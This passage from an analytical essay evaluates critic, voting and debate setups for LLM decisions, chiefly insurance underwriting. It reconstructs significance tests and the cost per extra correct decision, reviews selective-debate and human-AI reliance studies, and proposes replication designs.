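The left side averages about 0.18 over the tasks, so $p(1-p)$ averages at least 0.06. If the model runs twice on a task, one run is right and the other wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, which means this happens on at least 12% of tasks on average. A vote over several runs can correct mistakes on tasks that the model usually gets right. Roy and Singh used a low temperature and no long conversations with a simulated user, so their Proposer's answers probably varied less between runs, and a vote might have improved accuracy less.

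It is also unclear whether the full system started from the same draft that the Proposer submitted on its own. If the drafts differed, some of the roughly 42 changed decisions had nothing to do with the Critic. Those changes would add noise to the gain without biasing it.

Roy and Singh report no repeated runs, but this is a smaller problem. The result for each case already includes the random variation in each system's answer, so the p-value accounts for it. Repeated runs would make the estimate more precise. If this variation contributed half the variance, averaging five runs of each system would narrow the interval from 1.5–6.5 points to about 2–6.

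### The three-stage review's 1.5 points

Almasoud calls the three-stage review's lead over a single agent "modest but consistent" and reports no significance test. Each of the 302 cases was scored 0, 5 or 10, so the single agent's average of 48.5% is a total of 1,465 points and the review's 50.0% is 1,510. The 45-point difference equals nine half marks of 5 points each. The review leads the specialist panel, which averaged 49.8%, by one half mark.

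Whether nine half marks are significant depends on how closely the two systems' scores follow each other from case to case. If each system's scores have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the standard error of the gain is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Almasoud doesn't report $s$, but it would be about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 if a fifth of the cases earned half marks. The gain would then be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.96, which would mean that the review and the single agent got almost identical marks on almost every case. Wang's rule of thumb implies a correlation of about 0.5 for a typical pair of models. The 95% interval for the gain would then run from −3.6 to 6.6 points, and detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would take about 7,000 cases.

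The results by disease category show that the correlation was well below 0.96. The review did better than the single agent in 12 categories, worse in 11 and the same in 10, so its advantage was hardly consistent. The category averages also imply a minimum number of cases in each category. For bone diseases, for example, the single agent averaged 3.85 out of 10. If each case is marked 0, 5 or 10, that average requires at least 13 cases.

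With these minimum sizes, the improvements add up to at least 36 half marks. Since the net gain is nine, the losses must add up to at least 27. The most favourable assumption for the review is that these 63 half marks fell on 63 different cases and no other case changed. Even then, the gain is $9/\sqrt{63}$, or about 1.1, standard errors from zero. The narrowest possible 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 4.1 points, so the study can't show whether the review helps. With $s$ at 0.45, the correlation can't be above about 0.87.

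The debate's 21-point loss is far too large to be due to chance. Even if its scores had no correlation with the single agent's, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the interval would run from −28 to −14. The debate scored lower than the single agent in 28 of the 33 categories and higher in two.

### A checklist for small gains

Most of these checks take only a few minutes with the paper and a calculator.

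1. Convert the percentages into cases. Nine half marks are easier to judge than 1.5 points, and a count of 56.5 cases needs an explanation.
2. Look for the numbers of repaired and broken decisions. If they are missing, count every error by the old system as a repair and every error by the new one as a break, then run McNemar's test. This gives the weakest evidence that the two accuracies allow.
3. Find or calculate an interval for the gain itself.
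4. Count the other measures, prompts and systems that the researchers tried.
5. See whether the gain appears across subgroups or comes from a few of them.
6. Check that the baseline had as many calls and as many chances to revise.
7. Read the dataset's own documentation to see who made the labels and whether they answer the question that the study scored.
8. Find out who or what graded the answers, and whether they knew which system wrote each one.

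A mistake in an interval formula rarely changes the conclusion. A missing control, or labels that answer a different question, can change it completely.

### A replication that would settle the insurance result

Roy and Singh could resolve much of the uncertainty without new experiments by publishing each case file with its label, the Proposer's decision and the full system's decision. Readers could then count the repairs and breaks, and underwriters could check a sample of the labels.

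To find the cause of the gain, researchers need a new experiment on complete application files. Two underwriters would independently choose bind, decline or refer for each file before seeing any model output, and a third would settle disagreements. The Proposer would write one draft per file, and each draft would then go through three separate revisions:

- one with the Critic's objections to that draft
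- one with no objections, only a request to reconsider
- one with objections that the Critic wrote about another applicant's file

The fourth method would be a vote among three recommendations, one of which is the stored draft. The natural main comparison is between reconsidering the draft with the Critic's objections and reconsidering it without them.

This comparison needs more cases than the original study had. Suppose a second look accounts for two points of the four-point gain and the objections account for the other two. If one method is right and the other wrong on 8% of cases, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,600 cases. Running each method five times would reduce that to about 950 if randomness in the answers makes up half the variance.

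Researchers without access to real files could start with the second version of Snorkel AI's benchmark, which tests underwriting decisions based on incomplete evidence from several sources. Snorkel AI has archived the original. The best model listed for the new version scores 30.5%, so a critic would have plenty of errors to correct, but a gain there might not carry over to a Proposer that is already right 92% of the time.

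If reconsidering without the Critic's objections gives accuracy within two points of reconsidering with them, the insurer could probably drop the Critic and keep the reconsideration step.

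## Deciding when a critic or debate is worth its cost

Roy and Singh estimate that each insurance case cost $0.29 in model charges with the Proposer alone and $0.55 with the Critic. For every 100 cases, the insurer would pay an extra $26 and get four more decisions right, or $6.50 for each additional correct decision.

### The price of one more correct decision

If the extra $0.26 were the same for every case, the price would depend heavily on how hard the cases are.

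| Cases | Reported gain | Price of one more correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 point | $26.00 |
| Medium | 4 points | $6.50 |
| Complex | 8 points | $3.25 |
| All | 4 points | $6.50 |

These prices assume that the reported gains are accurate, despite the doubts about the labels and the missing controls. Chance alone could put the price anywhere between $4 and $17, based on the reconstructed interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points for the overall gain.

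The cost estimate may also be too low. It includes two passes through the model, a draft and a critique, but omits the revision the Proposer makes when the Critic finds a problem. A third pass on the 45% of cases that the Critic flagged would raise the cost to nearly $10.

Staff time can easily cost more than the model. At $60 an hour, the upper end of Roy and Singh's range for underwriters, one extra minute per case spent reading the Critic's objections costs $1. That would raise the price of an additional correct decision from $6.50 to $31.50.

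Roy and Singh justify the $0.26 by comparing it with labour savings of more than $60 per case, which come from replacing two hours of manual work with an AI draft. The Proposer alone provides those savings, and adding the Critic made each case take longer, according to Roy and Singh's own figures.

The Critic should also beat the next cheapest method. Suppose asking the Proposer to reconsider costs an extra $0.15 per case and raises accuracy by three points. Using the Critic instead costs another $0.11 per case and raises accuracy by one more point, so each additional correct decision costs $11.

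### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every error equally, but an insurer may lose far more by binding a bad policy than by turning away a good one. In the insurance test, an insurer would have to weigh the fall in improper approvals from 18 to 5 against the roughly 3% of the 500 cases (about 15) in which the full system was too cautious. Roy and Singh give no matching figure for the Proposer alone, so the Critic may have made excessive caution more or less common.

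Even if the Critic caused all 15 of those cases, the insurer would have avoided 13 improper approvals in exchange for 15 overcautious recommendations. Before model charges, that saves money if an improper approval costs at least 1.2 times as much as an overcautious recommendation. One bad policy can lead to a large claim, so the Critic looks worthwhile if the reported counts are right.

A more accurate system can be the worse choice. This example compares two invented systems on 500 cases, assuming each improper approval costs $10,000 and each needless refusal costs $1,000.

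| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Improper approvals | 5 | 18 |
| Needless refusals | 35 | 2 |
| Total cost of errors | $85,000 | $182,000 |

System B makes half as many errors, but they cost more than twice as much. It would be better only if an improper approval cost less than about 2.5 times as much as a needless refusal.

The repair-and-break formula can include these costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the first decision is wrong, $r$ the repair rate and $h$ the break rate. If a repair saves $G$, a break costs $L$ and the critic costs $c$ per case, the critic is worth running when

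$$p\,r\,G - (1-p)\,h\,L > c.$$

According to the reconstructed counts for the insurance test, the loop corrected 31 wrong decisions and made 11 correct ones wrong. If the average new error did more than about 2.8 times the harm that the average correction prevented, the Critic would do net harm even if it were free to run.

### Running it only on some cases

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the lowest chance of error at which a case should get a critic:

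$$p > \frac{c + hL}{rG + hL}$$

Suppose a repair saves $100 and a break costs $100. With the reconstructed rates from the insurance test, the threshold is a Proposer error rate of 3.3%. If the Critic never broke a right decision, the threshold would be 0.3%. Most of the benefit of using the Critic selectively therefore comes from protecting decisions that are already right, and little comes from saving on model charges. The Proposer was wrong on 2% of the simple cases, which is below the threshold, but the repair and break rates for those cases may differ from the average.

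$p$ is unknown for a new case, so a selective system needs a signal that predicts it and takes little compute. The simplest is the model's stated confidence, but Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) found in *iMAD* that wrong answers often came with high confidence too.

Their system looks for signs of hesitation in a model's response. In a single call, the model answers the question, argues for an alternative and rates its confidence in both. A program then measures 41 features of the response, such as hedging words and readability. A small neural network, trained on two other sets of questions, uses these features to decide whether to start a debate among three agents.

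The table shows their results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on three of their six tests. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens per question.

| Test | Single call | Vote among five | Debate on every question | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6%, 653 | 77.3%, 3,482 | 81.9%, 4,034 | 82.0%, 1,300 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8%, 764 | 88.2%, 3,772 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 89.2%, 1,010 |
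| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3%, 618 | 74.5%, 3,622 | 76.4%, 3,446 | 84.8%, 1,025 |

On MedQA, the system sent 13.5% of questions to debate. Debating every question corrected 11.9% of the answers but changed 6.6% from right to wrong. Selective debate corrected 7.1% and changed 1.7% from right to wrong, so it got about the same net gain with about a third of the tokens. Compared with a single call, selective debate used about 12,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, while debating every question used about 64,000.

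Fan and colleagues report that up to 95.9% of the system's choices about whether to debate were beneficial. That figure comes from a set of questions about images, where debate corrected only 4.9% of the answers, so by the same measure never debating would have been right 95.1% of the time. The vote was also a weak comparison if it used their default temperature of zero.

### Where debate is safe and where it is useful

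Disagreement among first answers is another signal that takes little compute to measure. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested it on 300 questions that require combining several facts from a text. The researchers compared a vote among a model's three first answers with a seven-call debate between two agents and a moderator. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

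| The three answers | Questions | Vote wrong, debate right | Vote right, debate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate rarely did harm. But it helped at a fairly similar rate in every row, between 13% and 22%, and 31 of the 47 questions it corrected were in the first two rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. (Their abstract says that 66% of the helpful debates followed unanimous votes. The table puts that share at 36%, and it reaches 66% only with the two-to-one votes included.)

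The signal is still more useful than that conclusion suggests, because the net effect matters to a builder. Debating only when all three answers differed raised Llama's accuracy from 40.3% with voting to 45.0%, and Ministral 3 8B's from 49.0% to 50.7%.

However, selective debate only slightly outperformed the best single policy. With Llama, that policy was debating every question, which scored 43.7%, and selective debate added 1.3 points (95% interval −3.7 to 5.3). With Ministral, it was voting on every question, and selective debate added 1.7 points (−1.7 to 4.0). Always choosing correctly between the vote and the debate would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral.

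The study also lacks a comparison between debate and a larger vote. When all three answers differ, none has a majority, and Llama's vote was right on only 16% of those questions. Adding a few more answers to the vote might have helped as much as a debate.

Hu and colleagues tried to find wrong answers among the unanimous ones by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and then whether to change or keep it. The model changed its answer on all 127 questions, including the 66 it had got right. This made the check useless for deciding when to debate, though the wording of the prompt may have caused the result.

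Their results also give reason to question iMAD's largest gain. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3% with a single call on 150 GSM8K problems, ten points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash scored in Fan and colleagues' test. Fan and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut some of Gemini's answers short. If so, the neural network may have learned partly to spot unfinished answers, which a longer limit would fix with less computation than a debate.

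*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes debates about how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse. Where the first prediction was least certain, debate improved 54 and made 41 worse. Where it was most certain, 62% of the 49 changes made the prediction worse. Both patterns favour debating only the uncertain cases, but either could be due to chance.

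### Calling a critic at uncertain steps

An agent that works through a long task can make a serious mistake at any step. The system in Park, Im and Kwon's *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) therefore decides at each step whether to call a critic. It calls the critic when the model's probabilities are spread widely across the permitted actions or the top two actions are nearly tied, and then takes the action the critic suggests. The critic is the same model with a different prompt.

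They tested this on 134 simulated household tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. The model also trained on its own successful attempts as it went along, so the fairest comparison gives every system the same training.

| Critic | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 57,000 |
| At every step | 74.2% | 341,000 |
| At uncertain steps | 78.3% | 56,000 |

Selective criticism used about a sixth of the tokens that constant criticism did. Its 4.1-point lead in completed tasks is much less certain, because it amounts to only five or six tasks. The constant critic in the table is also a different system. When Park and colleagues made their own critic intervene at every step, the agent completed only 62.0% of tasks, so the harm from constant criticism depends on the design.

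This theory of when to call a critic weighs the critic's cost against the chance that it corrects an error, but leaves out the chance that it replaces a correct action with a wrong one. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which some services don't provide. It was tested on simulated tasks with a clear measure of success, so an underwriting system would need its own test.

For the insurer, the simplest policy may be to run the Critic on every case. Skipping the 100 simple cases would have saved $26 and lost one correct decision. Checking only selected cases becomes more attractive when the method is an expensive debate, or when false alarms take up an underwriter's time.

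### What happens when a person has the final say

In Roy and Singh's design, an underwriter makes every binding decision, so the insurer should care most about how accurate the underwriter and the system are together, which Roy and Singh didn't measure. They warn that underwriters may rely too much on the system's recommendations, and suggest regularly comparing how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often those recommendations are right.

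More accurate recommendations could lead to worse final decisions if underwriters check them less carefully. Suppose the Proposer alone is wrong 8% of the time and underwriters catch 60% of its errors, so 3.2% of final decisions are wrong. With the Critic, 4% of recommendations are wrong. If underwriters then catch just 10% of those errors, 3.6% of final decisions are wrong.

No experiment covered here tested how people use a recommendation that a critic has already reviewed. The closest evidence is *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), in which 348 people predicted facts such as a stranger's income, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single adviser, but a larger panel brought no further gain. They relied too much on advisers that all agreed.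 One dissenting adviser reduced this overreliance, but wide disagreement confused people.

Agreement can reassure people even when it is no evidence of accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice on used-car prices was right 75% of the time whether or not its component outputs agreed, but people still treated agreement as a good sign. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team ignored correct advice 64.5% of the time. An underwriter might treat a Critic's approval as the same kind of confirmation.

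### Experiments on people and AI together

In several experiments, the effect of AI help on people's accuracy depended on what the AI showed them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts on which the AI was unsure. When the AI's judgement was right, showing them only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its judgement was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Other kinds of help led people to rely on the AI too much and brought no overall gain.

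*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a task closer to professional work, in which people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. They followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so relying on it was fairly safe.

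In two recent experiments, debates helped people more than a single adviser did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after hearing a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Accuracy after debate was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

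As in the earlier consultancy experiments, the adviser argued for an assigned answer, so these results may also overstate how much a debate would help an underwriter.

Some cases also mislead people no matter how the debate goes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 72% of the time on one mystery story and 29% on another. No type of reasoning they gave for their verdicts protected them from bias.

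### Showing the disagreement

An underwriter who sees only the final recommendation misses the Critic's objections. A full transcript includes them but takes a long time to read. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for debates about rare diseases, designed to avoid both problems. Each agent has a card showing its current diagnosis and whether that diagnosis has changed. A panel lists the active and resolved disagreements, with links to the test results in dispute.

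Twelve clinicians used this display for one case and a plain transcript for another, then rated both out of 7. With the display, they found it easier to see why agents disagreed (5.6 against 3.3) and to follow changes of opinion (6.2 against 3.8), and they reported less mental effort. Their confidence in their diagnoses hardly differed between the two. Kuai and colleagues didn't report whether the diagnoses were right, so the display may make a debate easier to follow without improving decisions. Four of the clinicians said they read the final consensus first and worked backwards, which could encourage them to accept it.

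For the restaurant, a useful record would put the application form's answer about liquor beside the cocktail list from the menu. Below that, it would show the Proposer's first recommendation, the Critic's objection and what changed in response. Objections the Proposer rejected should stay visible. The system could also ask the underwriter about the disputed fact before showing its recommendation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made people better at telling when to follow its advice, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

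Asking underwriters to decide every case before seeing the recommendation would guard against over-reliance, but it would bring back most of the two hours of manual work. Asking for this on only a random sample of cases would take less time and would show how often the recommendation changes a right decision to a wrong one.

To test whether the Critic improves final decisions, an insurer could randomly give underwriters the Proposer's draft, the revised recommendation alone, or the revised recommendation with the record of disagreement. It would then score the underwriters' decisions against independent expert labels and record how long each decision took.
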